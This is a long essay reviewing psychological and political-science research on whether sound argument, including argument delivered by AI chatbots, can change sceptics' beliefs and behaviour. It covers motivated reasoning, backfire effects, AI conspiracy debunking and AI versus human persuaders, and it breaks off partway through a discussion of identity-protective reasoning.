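# Can a Competent AI Win Over a Sceptical Public by Sound Argument Alone?

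## The question, and the steps from a sound argument to compliance

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. Most of the recent research on it concerns chatbots, which run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to reply to whatever a user types. Researchers study the subject mainly because they fear misuse by political campaigns, swindlers or the AI systems themselves. The AI considered here, by contrast, gives good advice, is right about what will follow if people take it, and is not allowed to force anyone. Its public includes many sceptics, who disbelieve its conclusion, distrust the AI, or both. The question is whether sound argument alone could get them to comply.

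Human experts have already faced a version of this problem. After an article in *The Lancet* linked a childhood vaccine to autism, scientists produced overwhelming evidence against the link, and the journal retracted the article in 2010. Some parents still refused the vaccine. *Countering False Beliefs* (2017), a review of how to correct scientific misinformation, concludes that agreement among scientists is not enough to produce agreement among the public. Belief in the link peaked in the early 2000s, so the evidence may have persuaded some people, but it did not end the belief.

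### Five things a doctor might do

A doctor who wants a reluctant patient to have a heart operation has the same problem on a small scale.

The doctor could offer her patient a sound argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. For example, the argument that all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time machine, so all toasters are time machines, is valid but unsound because its premises are false. The doctor might argue that the operation gives her patient a better chance of ten more years than any other treatment, that he cares more about those years than about avoiding the operation, and that anyone in that position should have the operation, so he should.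 This argument is valid, so the uncertainty is all in whether its premises are true, as it is with most practical advice.

Persuasion is a wider category than sound argument. Simon (2026) describes it in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. If a doctor convinces a patient by sincerely citing a survival figure that later turns out to be wrong, she has persuaded the patient with an unsound argument.

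Manipulation works by deceiving people or by getting round their judgement. The doctor manipulates if she exaggerates the danger of waiting, or if she makes the patient doubt his own mind so that he will rely on hers. Both tactics resemble ones among the ten listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). The entry also describes a harder case, in which a surgeon deliberately tells patients that 90% survive an operation rather than that 10% die. Both statements are true and report the same fact, but some evidence suggests that patients choose the operation more readily when they hear the first. Philosophers disagree about whether the surgeon is manipulating them. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, says that distinguishing manipulation from persuasion, coercion and physical force is both important and difficult. It is therefore also difficult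 to judge what an AI achieved "by argument alone".

Force means securing an action by threat, penalty or physical constraint. The doctor uses force if she threatens to withdraw all the patient's other treatment unless he signs. Kiener notes in *Coercion* that coerced consent to a medical procedure is invalid.

Finally, compliance is doing what the advice asks. The patient complies if he has the operation. He may do so because the argument convinced him, because he trusts the doctor, or because his wife pressed him to go. He doesn't comply if he agrees with the whole argument but never books the operation.

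### Errors, wishes and ends

People who doubt that argument would work often say that the public is not reliably logical. They may mean that people make errors of deduction. For example, someone in the 1990s might have reasoned that John Paul II must be a pope because he lived at the Vatican and every pope lives there. The argument looked good because every statement in it was true, but the conclusion does not follow from the premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the fault with another argument of the same form: all basketballs are round, the Earth is round, so the Earth is a basketball. The obvious remedy for such errors is to show the person a parallel case, and an AI can do this without running out of patience.

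Or they may mean motivated reasoning, which is judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. A person can do this without making any error in deduction. A patient who dreads surgery asks who funded the trial, finds that the average subject was younger than he is, and wants to see a second study, but then accepts his neighbour's story about a herbal cure without asking anything. Each of his objections may be fair, but he raises them only against the claim he dislikes. When the unwelcome conclusion would also put him at odds with a group he belongs to, this is called identity-protective reasoning. It takes experiments to find out how common and persistent these habits are, but they clearly pose a different problem from bad deduction, since making an argument clearer may only make it easier for him to attack. A flaw in one argument for the operation also doesn't show that the operation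 is a bad idea, but someone who hopes it is has little reason to look further once he finds one.

Some disagreements involve neither fault. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Reason discovers what causes what, which matters only to someone who already wants or fears one of the effects. Hume therefore thought reason could correct a desire only by showing that it rests on a false belief, as when a man stops longing for a fruit once he learns that it tastes bad, or that the means he has chosen will not get him what he wants. In Hume's most famous example, a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than get a scratch on his finger makes no mistake of reasoning.

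Many philosophers reject this as an account of what reason is, but here we need only a weaker point that survives their objections. Premises that only describe what an operation will do cannot entail that the patient should have it without a further premise about what is worth having. If he refuses because he wrongly believes that half of all patients die on the table, the doctor can argue with him about that. But if he would rather have two good summers at home than ten years of clinics, no survival statistic settles whether he should have the operation.

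Even if the AI's advice is right about the facts and about the best means to an end, it may not persuade someone who does not share that end. The AI can offer a sound argument to sceptics who share the end, but for the others it has to find another of their ends that the advice also serves, and there may not be one. Real disputes mix disagreement about facts with disagreement about ends. A parent who objects to the state deciding about vaccines may spend the whole evening arguing about side effects, and proving the parent wrong about those would not change the parent's mind about the state.

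### From hearing to doing

Even if the patient wants the ten years and the argument is sound, much can still go wrong before the operation. The social psychologist William McGuire, building on persuasion research at Yale in the 1940s and 1950s, divided persuasion into twelve steps, which The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm* lists. A person must be exposed to the message, attend to it, take an interest, understand it, learn any skills it calls for, yield to it, store it in memory, retrieve it later, make a decision based on it, act, find the action rewarding, and make the new position part of himself. Each step depends on success at all the earlier ones.

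Five steps are sufficient here. People have to hear the argument, understand it, believe it, remember it and act on it. The advice achieves its aim only if enough people complete all five.

Getting people to hear an argument is harder than it seems. *Improving Health Literacy Responsiveness*, a study of brochures in doctors' waiting rooms, cites earlier work in twelve British pharmacies where uptake of health leaflets ranged from 50% to 72%. Those customers were already in the pharmacy, and those who took a leaflet may not have read it.

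The losses also multiply, because each step can work only on the people who got through the one before. In an invented example where four in five people pass each of the five steps, the share who end up acting is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If 95% pass four of the steps but only 20% believe the conclusion, the share is about 16%, and perfecting the other four steps would raise it only to 20%. If nobody passes one step, nobody acts. *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model* (Huhman, Heitzler and Wong, 2004) describes how the planners of a US campaign to get children exercising used McGuire's steps to keep their expectations realistic, since a campaign loses part of its audience at every stage and so needs very wide exposure to produce a measurable effect.

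Whether 33% is a good result depends on the purpose. Treating one patient requires only that patient's agreement. A referendum needs a bare majority of those who vote, and stopping a contagious disease can require nearly everyone to comply.

People can comply without going through every step in the chain. Huhman and colleagues expected some younger children to skip forming an intention and simply start playing, sometimes because a parent had stepped in. A patient may forget all the doctor's reasons and still hold the conclusion. A man who never believed the argument may have the operation anyway because his daughter drove him there. If any one step fails, the argument does not secure a person's compliance, but they may still comply for some other reason.

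### How to read a persuasion experiment

Most of the direct evidence on whether an AI can change minds comes from one type of experiment. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran a large example with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their participants were online volunteers paid about £12 an hour. In the studies of political attitudes, each participant rated their agreement with a stance on British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a typed conversation with a randomly assigned partner, which was an AI instructed to argue for the stance, a human with the same task, or an AI that chatted about something non-political. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of six exchanges and 14 minutes. After the conversation, participants rated the stance again.

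The people who got the neutral chat are the control group, which is needed because ratings change even when nobody argues. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), control participants who started with high ratings gave lower ones at a later follow-up. This is called regression to the mean. An unusually high answer is partly due to chance, so the next one tends to be closer to the average. Without a control group, a researcher could mistake that change for persuasion.

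An effect "in points" is therefore a difference between groups. Across the first two studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who had talked to the AI ended 13.9 points closer to the stance than comparable people in the control group. Simon compares a shift of around 10 points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, while still preferring white wine.

An average shift of ten points could mean that everybody moved by ten, or that one person in five moved by fifty and the rest did not move, so it helps to know how many sceptics changed sides. Hackenburg and colleagues report that 48% of those who had opposed the stance supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders. This counts strongly against the view that opponents cannot be reached. But the 48% includes people who moved from 45 to 55, and a person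 at 55 will not yet go to much trouble for the stance.

Studies that use different scales often report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot's effect fell by 6.8 points, or 0.25 standard deviations, when participants learned that it intended to persuade them. One standard deviation on that scale was therefore about 27 points. If answers in the British studies varied as widely, 13.9 points would be roughly half a standard deviation.

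To preregister a study, researchers publish what they will measure and how they will test it before collecting any data, so they cannot go through twenty outcomes afterwards and report only the one that came out well. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered their four experiments, but not the follow-up survey they sent out months later.

These experiments do not test every step equally. Participants hear the argument because they are paid to take part; *Improving Health Literacy Responsiveness* points out that attention in communication studies often comes from the research setting rather than the message. The second rating measures belief, at least for the moment. Testing whether people remember the argument requires a follow-up, and testing whether they act on it requires giving them something to do. In one study, for example, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants the chance to donate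 part of a £1 bonus to charity. People who would refuse to talk to a chatbot about politics never enter the sample. The researchers also did not tell participants whether their partner was human or AI, so distrust of AI had less opportunity to interfere than it would in the case at issue.

A result in points also measures only persuasion, so researchers must check separately whether the arguments were sound. Hackenburg and colleagues ran an automated check that extracted the factual claims from the persuaders' messages and searched the web to verify them.

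### Five answers

There are five main positions on the question, and they differ largely over which step between a sound argument and compliance fails. The most hopeful is that the steps usually hold, and good evidence that addresses people's actual doubts wins over most of them, including most sceptics. The second is that the process fails at belief, because identity, fear and dogma stop people from accepting conclusions they do not want. The third is that the sceptics have good reason to discount what a much cleverer arguer says if they cannot check it, since it could make a false conclusion look just as convincing. The fourth is that a capable AI will get its way, but mostly through charm, framing, selective evidence or pressure rather than logic. The fifth is that people follow advisers they trust, so a patient who has an operation has mostly decided to trust the doctor.

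## The view that good evidence moves most people

The most hopeful of the five positions rests on the fact that sceptics rarely hear a good argument, and so have rarely had the chance to reject one. For example, a parent who worries about one ingredient in a vaccine gets a leaflet saying that vaccines are safe. A man who thinks the US government brought down the World Trade Center has spent years reading about the melting point of steel, and his brother-in-law, who hasn't, tells him he is being ridiculous.

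Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suggest two reasons why facts so often seem to fail against conspiracy theories. Committed believers often know more about their theory than the people who argue with them. Two people may also believe the same theory because of different evidence, so a general rebuttal can fail to address either person's evidence. An AI that knows the subject could answer each person's own reasons.

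### Lazy advocates and careful judges

Good arguments can only win people over if people can recognise them, and psychologists have spent decades showing how badly people reason. Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), think much of that research tested reasoning on tasks it did not evolve for. According to their argumentative theory, reasoning evolved mainly so that people could convince others with arguments and judge other people's arguments.

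Mercier and Sperber start from the fact that listening to other people is useful but risky, since speakers may lie. Listeners protect themselves by judging how far to trust the speaker and by checking whether the claim fits what they already believe. If a claim fits badly and the listener doesn't trust the speaker, the speaker can still begin from premises the listener accepts and show that rejecting the conclusion would be less coherent than accepting it. For example, a doctor whose patient distrusts her can argue from figures published by a hospital he trusts. If they are right, people developed argument partly to convince listeners who won't take their word for something, and the AI will meet many such listeners.

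Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts that people will be biased and lazy when they produce arguments, but more careful when they judge arguments against their own views. Someone who wants to convince others has good reason to look for arguments on his own side, and can offer a superficial one first and improve it only if somebody objects. Mercier and Sperber cite a 1979 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo in which students heard arguments for introducing a comprehensive final exam. Students who would have to take the exam responded much more to strong arguments than to weak ones. One strong argument gave evidence that graduate schools prefer applicants who have passed such an exam, while a weak one was a graduate student's complaint that undergraduates should take exams like this because he has to. The students presumably didn't want another exam, but they could still tell the strong arguments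 from the weak ones.

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) compared how people produce arguments with how they judge them, by tricking people into judging their own. They asked 237 Americans to solve five short logic problems and explain their answers. They then showed them each problem again with an answer and explanation from "another participant", and let them change their minds. On one problem, the researchers falsely told participants that they had given a different answer, and presented their real answer and explanation as someone else's. Among the people who did not notice, 56% rejected their own argument. Those whose original answer was wrong rejected it 66% of the time, compared with 41% for those whose answer was right.

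The researchers excluded the 53% of participants who said afterwards that they had noticed the switch. People who had solved the problem correctly noticed more often, so the remaining sample contained a larger share of people who had got it wrong. Even they could distinguish good arguments from bad ones to some extent, but they also rejected 41% of the good ones, which is a high failure rate for an AI that relies on sound argument alone.

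In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave 42 students in Paris three problems like this one: A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. After answering, each student read a short explanation from an earlier participant, without being told who that person was or how sure they felt. Students who had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one switched in 45% of cases. No student with the right answer switched to the wrong one.

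This is close to the evidence that would support the hopeful view, since a stranger's written argument persuaded students without charm or authority, and only when it was correct. But in the other 55% of cases, students kept their wrong answer after reading a short proof.

### The Wason task

Discussion can do more than a single written argument, as a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason shows. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. The task is to say which cards one must turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

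Most people choose the A, and many also choose the 4, but the correct answer is A and 7. An odd number on the back of the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel on the back of the 7, which people tend to miss. Turning over the 4 is pointless because the rule doesn't say that every even number has a vowel on its back, so nothing there could break it.

Only about 10% of people solve this alone, but Mercier and Sperber report that groups that discussed it reached 80%. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) cites two other experiments with smaller improvements, from 9% to 50% and from 20% to 63%.

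Psychologists call the usual pattern "truth wins", meaning that once one member understands the problem, she can convince the rest. This can't explain all the improvement. If one person in ten can solve the puzzle, a group of five has only a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including such a person. So if groups reach 80%, many must find the answer even though no member could solve it alone. Mercier and Sperber say that members can each be partly right, and that discussion helps the group keep the right parts. For example, one member might see that the 4 is irrelevant while another notices the 7.

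Trouche and colleagues tested whether groups simply follow whoever sounds most certain. Using other reasoning problems, they found that the member with the right answer nearly always convinced the group, even when someone else was more confident. Many of the others could then solve new problems of the same kind alone, which they couldn't have done if they had only copied an answer. But people do sometimes follow a more confident partner into error, as in an earlier experiment, described in the same article, where pairs solved easy mathematical problems. The more confident partner was wrong in 12 of the pairs, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer.

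Groups are also worse at rejecting bad arguments than at accepting good ones. Massolo and colleagues asked 239 Argentinian students, working alone or in groups, whether the conclusions of various short arguments followed from their premises. Groups judged 81% of the valid arguments correctly, compared with 68% for individuals. On invalid arguments, groups did no better than individuals, and they did worse when the conclusion was believable. This is a smaller problem when an AI gives sound arguments to people who disagree with it, since they have a reason to look for flaws, than when someone else gives them a bad argument for what they already believe.

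In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, Evans (2011) replies to Mercier and Sperber that even if reasoning evolved for argument, people came to use it for reflection and decisions too. This is compatible with the hopeful view, which depends on how well people judge arguments now, not on why they acquired the ability. Mercier and Sperber (2019) add that people consistently underestimate how well exchanging arguments works. According to Massolo and colleagues, even specialists in the psychology of reasoning underestimate how much discussion helps with the Wason task. Some of the common pessimism about argument may therefore be mistaken.

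But the Wason task is unusually favourable to argument. The task contains everything needed to prove the answer, and accepting that answer doesn't put people at odds with their friends. A parent deciding about a vaccine has to rely on trials that he can't rerun, and may belong to a group that has already taken a position.

### Evidence on political questions

For several years, a famous finding suggested that giving political opponents evidence could strengthen the beliefs it was meant to weaken. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave participants mock news articles, including one suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the US invasion in 2003. Some participants also read a correction saying that an official US report had found no stockpiles. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely than those who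 didn't to say that Iraq had had the weapons. This became known as the backfire effect. If it were common, the AI would often do better not to argue with its opponents.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested how common the backfire effect was. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) describes five experiments with more than 10,100 people, covering 52 issues on which they thought corrections might backfire. No correction reliably triggered the effect. People generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts were awkward for their own side. Nyhan and Reifler later worked with Wood and Porter on a study of corrections to Donald Trump's claims. His supporters' factual beliefs became more accurate, but they didn't like him any less.

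Another political scientist, Alexander Coppock, found a similar pattern in persuasion on policy. In the experiments he discusses in *Persuasion in Parallel*, researchers randomly assign some participants to see an argument or piece of evidence and others to see nothing relevant. He then compares how it affects the people most likely to welcome it and those most likely to resist it. Both groups tend to move in the direction of the evidence by similar, usually small, amounts, which is called parallel updating.

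People can respond to evidence and still disagree as much as before. Suppose that supporters of a policy rate it at 80 on average, opponents rate it at 20, and a new study raises both groups' ratings by 5 points. The averages are now 85 and 25, still 60 points apart. A journalist who interviews both groups the next day may conclude that nobody listened, even though both groups moved. Persistent disagreement is therefore weak evidence that arguments don't work.

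The same example shows why small effects may not be enough. Moving the average opponent to the midpoint would take five more equally persuasive studies, assuming that their effects add up and last. A chatbot can give six good reasons in a single reply, which a newspaper article rarely does.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues began the modern research on AI debunking with a harder test, belief in conspiracy theories. Psychologists had often explained such belief by the needs it satisfies, like certainty or control. If that is right, facts should do little to change believers' minds.

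In the experiments, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarised the theory in a single statement, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone who rated it below the midpoint, then gave the AI each remaining participant's reasons and rating. In the first study, the AI tried to talk 60% of participants out of their theory over three rounds of conversation. The other 40%, the control group, discussed a neutral topic with it. Conversations across the studies averaged 8.4 minutes, and the researchers told participants they were talking to an AI.

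Belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who had discussed their theory with the AI than in the control group. In a second study with slightly different questions, the difference was 12.3 points. After the first study's conversations, 27.4% of those who had argued with the AI rated their theory below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Ratings ten days and two months later did not differ significantly from those given just after the conversation. The effect was still 12.7 points when the researchers assumed that the 14% of participants who missed the follow-up had returned fully to their original belief.

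These detailed figures come from the original 2024 manuscript. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues published a correction to the data and analyses. The main analyses now include 2,044 people, down from 2,190. In their summary, they still report that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect remained two months later. A 20% fall would take someone from 80 to 64.

In the original analysis, the AI also swayed people who, according to theories of motivated reasoning, should have resisted it. Belief in theories about fraud in the 2020 US election fell by 10.6 points, and belief in theories about COVID-19 fell by 11.8 points. Among people who said their theory was extremely important to their worldview, belief fell by 5.8 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 11.4. Belief fell less among people who had less trust in AI or public institutions, but the typical estimate for those with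 minimal trust in AI was still a fall of nearly 10 points.

The AI did this with mostly accurate arguments. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of its claims as true, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues have since reported in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that AI conversations also weaken beliefs that have been central to anti-Jewish prejudice for centuries. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that people who are attached to a belief cannot respond to evidence against it. They are easier to explain if earlier attempts failed partly because the evidence was too general.

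### AI against human experts

Hackenburg and colleagues made their AI systems compete with skilled, well-prepared people who had money at stake, because a comparison with a neutral chat can't show whether a well-prepared person would have done as well as the AI.

Their first human competitors were 132 ordinary online workers, with a £10 bonus for the best tenth. They also ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 such workers and invited back about the top tenth, of whom 87 took part. Then they recruited 56 elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in a major international competition and four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. The four best persuaders in each of these stronger groups won between £250 and £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned roughly £8 extra per conversation, depending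 on how persuasive they were relative to the AI. The debaters chose the policy questions that every human group would argue about, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation.

| Human persuaders | Effect compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
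| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human results also support the hopeful view, since even ordinary workers moved strangers by almost 5 points in a short typed conversation. But the AI beat every human group. It led on all ten policy questions, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. The highest of the 318 individual estimates that Hackenburg and colleagues made for human persuaders was 9.9 points, which did not exceed the AI's average.

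The researchers then tried to help the debaters catch up. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them chat with the AI that had beaten them and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also see what the AI would have said next at any point in an old conversation. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their effect rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance. When the researchers compared each group of debaters only with the AI conversations in the same study, the AI's lead was 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after it.

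The AI lost its lead when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Under these limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say in a conversation, not from making each point better than a champion debater would.

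We would expect this result if sceptics had heard too few good arguments, because a persuader who can offer more of them is more likely to offer one that answers a particular person's doubt. We would also expect it if long, rapid replies impress people who don't check them, so we cannot distinguish between these explanations from the result alone.

### The people who did not move

Perhaps the most encouraging result for the hopeful view is that the AI won over 48% of initial opponents. But the other 52% still did not support the stance right after talking to an AI that had just outperformed world champions at persuasion. Some of the 48% would probably have crossed the midpoint anyway, because of regression to the mean. In the first conspiracy study, nearly three-quarters of the people who argued with the AI still rated their theory at or above the midpoint.

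"Good evidence moves most people" can mean that most people become somewhat less sure of their view, or that most people change sides. These experiments support the first claim much better than the second, but they don't prove either. An average change doesn't show how many people moved, and nobody can observe what the same person would have answered without the conversation.

Researchers can partly address this problem by estimating the effect separately for different groups of people. Costello and colleagues did this using characteristics such as age, trust and the importance of the theory, and the estimated falls ranged from 6.6 to 20.5 points. They found an effect in every group. This makes it less likely that evidence fails to persuade some large, easily identified group, but each group could still include individuals whose beliefs didn't change at all.

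Individuals can differ widely in how easily an AI persuades them, even on questions unrelated to politics. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz while an AI argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. On average, quiz takers chose the answer the AI argued for 67.5% of the time, but individual rates ranged from 10% to 100%. Some of those who resisted were right to do so, since the AI was sometimes trying to mislead them.

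An AI could also go back to the people it failed to convince. If each conversation won over 48% of the remaining opponents, three conversations would win over 86% of the original opponents (1 − 0.52³). But each later conversation would be with people whom the earlier ones had failed to move, so it would probably convince a smaller share than the one before. How many opponents would be left depends on whether they have doubts that a better argument could answer, or would find a reason to reject any argument for the AI's conclusion.

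## The view that identity, fear and dogma defeat argument

The second position starts from the people whom arguments fail to persuade. On this view, what people want, fear or hold sacred determines whether they will consider an argument, and its quality matters only if they do.

### Reasons for a conclusion one already wants

The standard account of how this happens is social psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which distinguishes two goals that people bring to a question. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer.

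According to Kunda, people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would convince a neutral observer, and they draw the conclusion only if they can build one. They are biased in how they search for material. For example, a student who wants to believe that she will do well at university remembers more of her successes than her failures. Each memory may be accurate, so she feels objective and doesn't notice that she could have made the opposite case from other memories.

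In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Heavy and light consumers among the men showed no such difference, although men had presumably heard much the same about caffeine. Among women, the difference appeared only when the article called the health risks serious. This suggests that the women who consumed a lot doubted the article because it threatened them, not just because they knew something that light consumers didn't.

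In a later experiment by Sherman and Kunda, people read a detailed description of a study on caffeine and a disease. Those with reason to dislike its conclusion listed fewer strengths in its methods and rated the methods as less sound. But they still rated the study's strong parts above its weak ones. Kunda concludes that people believe what they want to "only to the extent that reason permits".

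Kunda's account is less bleak for the AI than the view's name suggests. If she is right, the AI can win over a reluctant patient by leaving him no plausible reason to reject its conclusion, although it needs a better argument for him than for a patient who wants the operation. Her account also limits how much support the hopeful view can draw from the students who preferred strong arguments for an exam they would have to sit. Kunda points out that experiments of this kind don't show that people judge fairly, because researchers rarely compare reluctant people with people who would welcome the conclusion. The students may have recognised the strong arguments as strong and still underrated them.

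An AI might also try to make people care more about accuracy. Kunda reviews experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgements to others were less prone to several common biases. But the expectation reduced bias only if people had it before they saw the evidence. Caring more about accuracy also doesn't help people who know no better way of reasoning about the problem, and it can make their judgements worse if they think harder with a bad method.

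### Opposite lessons from the same studies

The most famous experiment on this subject is Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 48 with firm views on capital punishment, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding that it did not. One study compared murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so that a dislike of one method couldn't lead the students as a group to reject one conclusion more often.

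For each study, the students read a card with the result, then a description of the method with criticisms and replies. They gave each study a score from −8 to 8 for how well the researchers had conducted it. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people online and found a very similar pattern.

| Average rating of how well researchers had conducted the study | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents of the death penalty |
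|---|---|---|
| Original: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Original: study finding no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Repeat: study finding deterrence | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| Repeat: study finding no deterrence | 0.8 | 2.3 |

In 1979, students on both sides rated the study that supported their view more highly. Supporters of the death penalty also said that reading the two studies had made them more favourable to it, by 1.5 on the same kind of scale, and opponents said it had made them less favourable, by 1.7. If balanced evidence has this effect, an AI that honestly presents both sides could leave the public more divided.

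But when the students had read only the study's result, supporters and opponents both reported moving towards it, whichever side it favoured. They turned against the unwelcome study only after reading its details and some objections to it. Kunda takes this as further evidence that people accept unwelcome findings when they can't refute them. This creates a problem for an honest AI, because admitting the weaknesses of its evidence gives reluctant listeners reasons to reject it.

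The evidence that the students became more extreme also has two problems. First, the researchers asked the students how much their views had changed, which people may not know. According to Guess and Coppock, none of the repeat experiments that measured attitudes before and after found that the two sides moved apart. Second, there was no control group. Every student saw both studies, so the experiment couldn't show the effect of either study on its own.

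Guess and Coppock fixed this by randomly assigning people to different combinations of studies for and against deterrence, or to neither. Both sides then tended to move towards the evidence, the same parallel pattern Coppock found elsewhere. For example, each study finding no deterrent effect lowered conservatives' belief in deterrence by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Their attitude to the death penalty itself moved only about half as much, perhaps because people have other reasons for supporting it.

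People who criticise a study more harshly because they dislike its conclusion can still learn from it. Opposing sides sometimes move further apart in their views, but Kuhn and Lao found in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that this was infrequent when people examined mixed evidence.

### How people defend a political view

The political scientists Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, suspected that earlier experiments had used arguments too bland to provoke anyone. They took their own arguments about gun control and affirmative action from real campaigners, including the National Rifle Association, which opposes gun control, and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. They ran two studies, with 126 and 136 students.

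In one task, Taber and Lodge showed students a grid of 16 hidden arguments, each labelled with the group that had made it, and let them open eight. They told the students to be even-handed, since they would have to explain the issue to other students. But the most politically knowledgeable third chose arguments from their own side 70–75% of the time. In this third, opponents of gun control opened an average of six arguments from the NRA or the Republican Party and two from groups that supported gun control.

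In another task, everyone rated the same four arguments for a policy and four against. Students with strong views or good political knowledge rated the arguments for their own side as stronger, and spent 25–50% longer reading the opposing ones. Taber and Lodge asked students in the second study to list their thoughts, and found that they had used the extra time to argue back. The students accepted arguments for their own side with little comment but wrote a good deal about the opposing ones, nearly all of it critical. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, had found the same combination of longer scrutiny and lower ratings.

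This counts against the hope that a better-informed public would be easier to persuade. The students with the least political knowledge showed little bias, while the most knowledgeable knew more that they could use to object. After rating arguments about affirmative action, the most knowledgeable third held views about 27% further from neutral than before. Unlike the 1979 experiment, this one measured attitudes before and after with several questions. But it too had no control group that answered the questions twice without reading any arguments, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments.

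Taber and Lodge also accept that some of this behaviour could be reasonable. Someone who has thought about gun control for years has grounds for trusting her own view over a paragraph from a lobby group. Her choice of what to read would be harder to defend, since she can't learn that she is wrong from arguments she never opens. An AI's argument can therefore fail because people's motives keep them from reading it.

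### What it costs to disagree with one's friends

Political knowledge might make people more stubborn for a reason that has little to do with error. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, argue that on some questions it makes sense for an individual to believe whatever his group believes. An ordinary person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate or on policy, so being mistaken hardly harms him. But if his friends and colleagues treat the question as a test of loyalty, he could lose their trust, and perhaps his job, by giving an answer they reject.

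As a rough example with invented numbers, suppose the right policy would be worth £100,000 to a man over his life, and the chance that his opinion decides whether the government adopts it is one in ten million. Being right is then worth a penny to him. He would lose more than that if his brother-in-law stopped inviting him to barbecues because of his opinion. Being right is worth more to him if he cares about the benefit to everyone else, since millions of people would share it. It is also worth more to a patient considering a heart operation, who may die if he gets the facts wrong.

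Kahan and colleagues compare the result to a tragedy of the commons, in which people acting in their own interest together ruin something they all need. If everyone protects their standing in their group, the public may never agree on the facts it needs to protect itself. An AI could explain this collective problem perfectly without changing any individual's reasons for staying loyal to their group.

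The theory that political disputes over science come from loyalty also implies that people who are good with numbers may disagree more, because they are better at finding support for their group's position. If the disputes came from poor understanding, those people should disagree less. Kahan and colleagues tested this by giving 1,111 American adults a problem about a new skin cream.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
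|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

About 75% of the people who used the cream got better, against 84% of those who didn't, so the cream group did worse. The comparison has to use proportions because the groups differ in size. Most people's first impression is that the cream works, since 223 of its users got better and only 75 got worse, and 223 is also more than the 107 who got better without it. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both of these common shortcuts would lead to the wrong answer.

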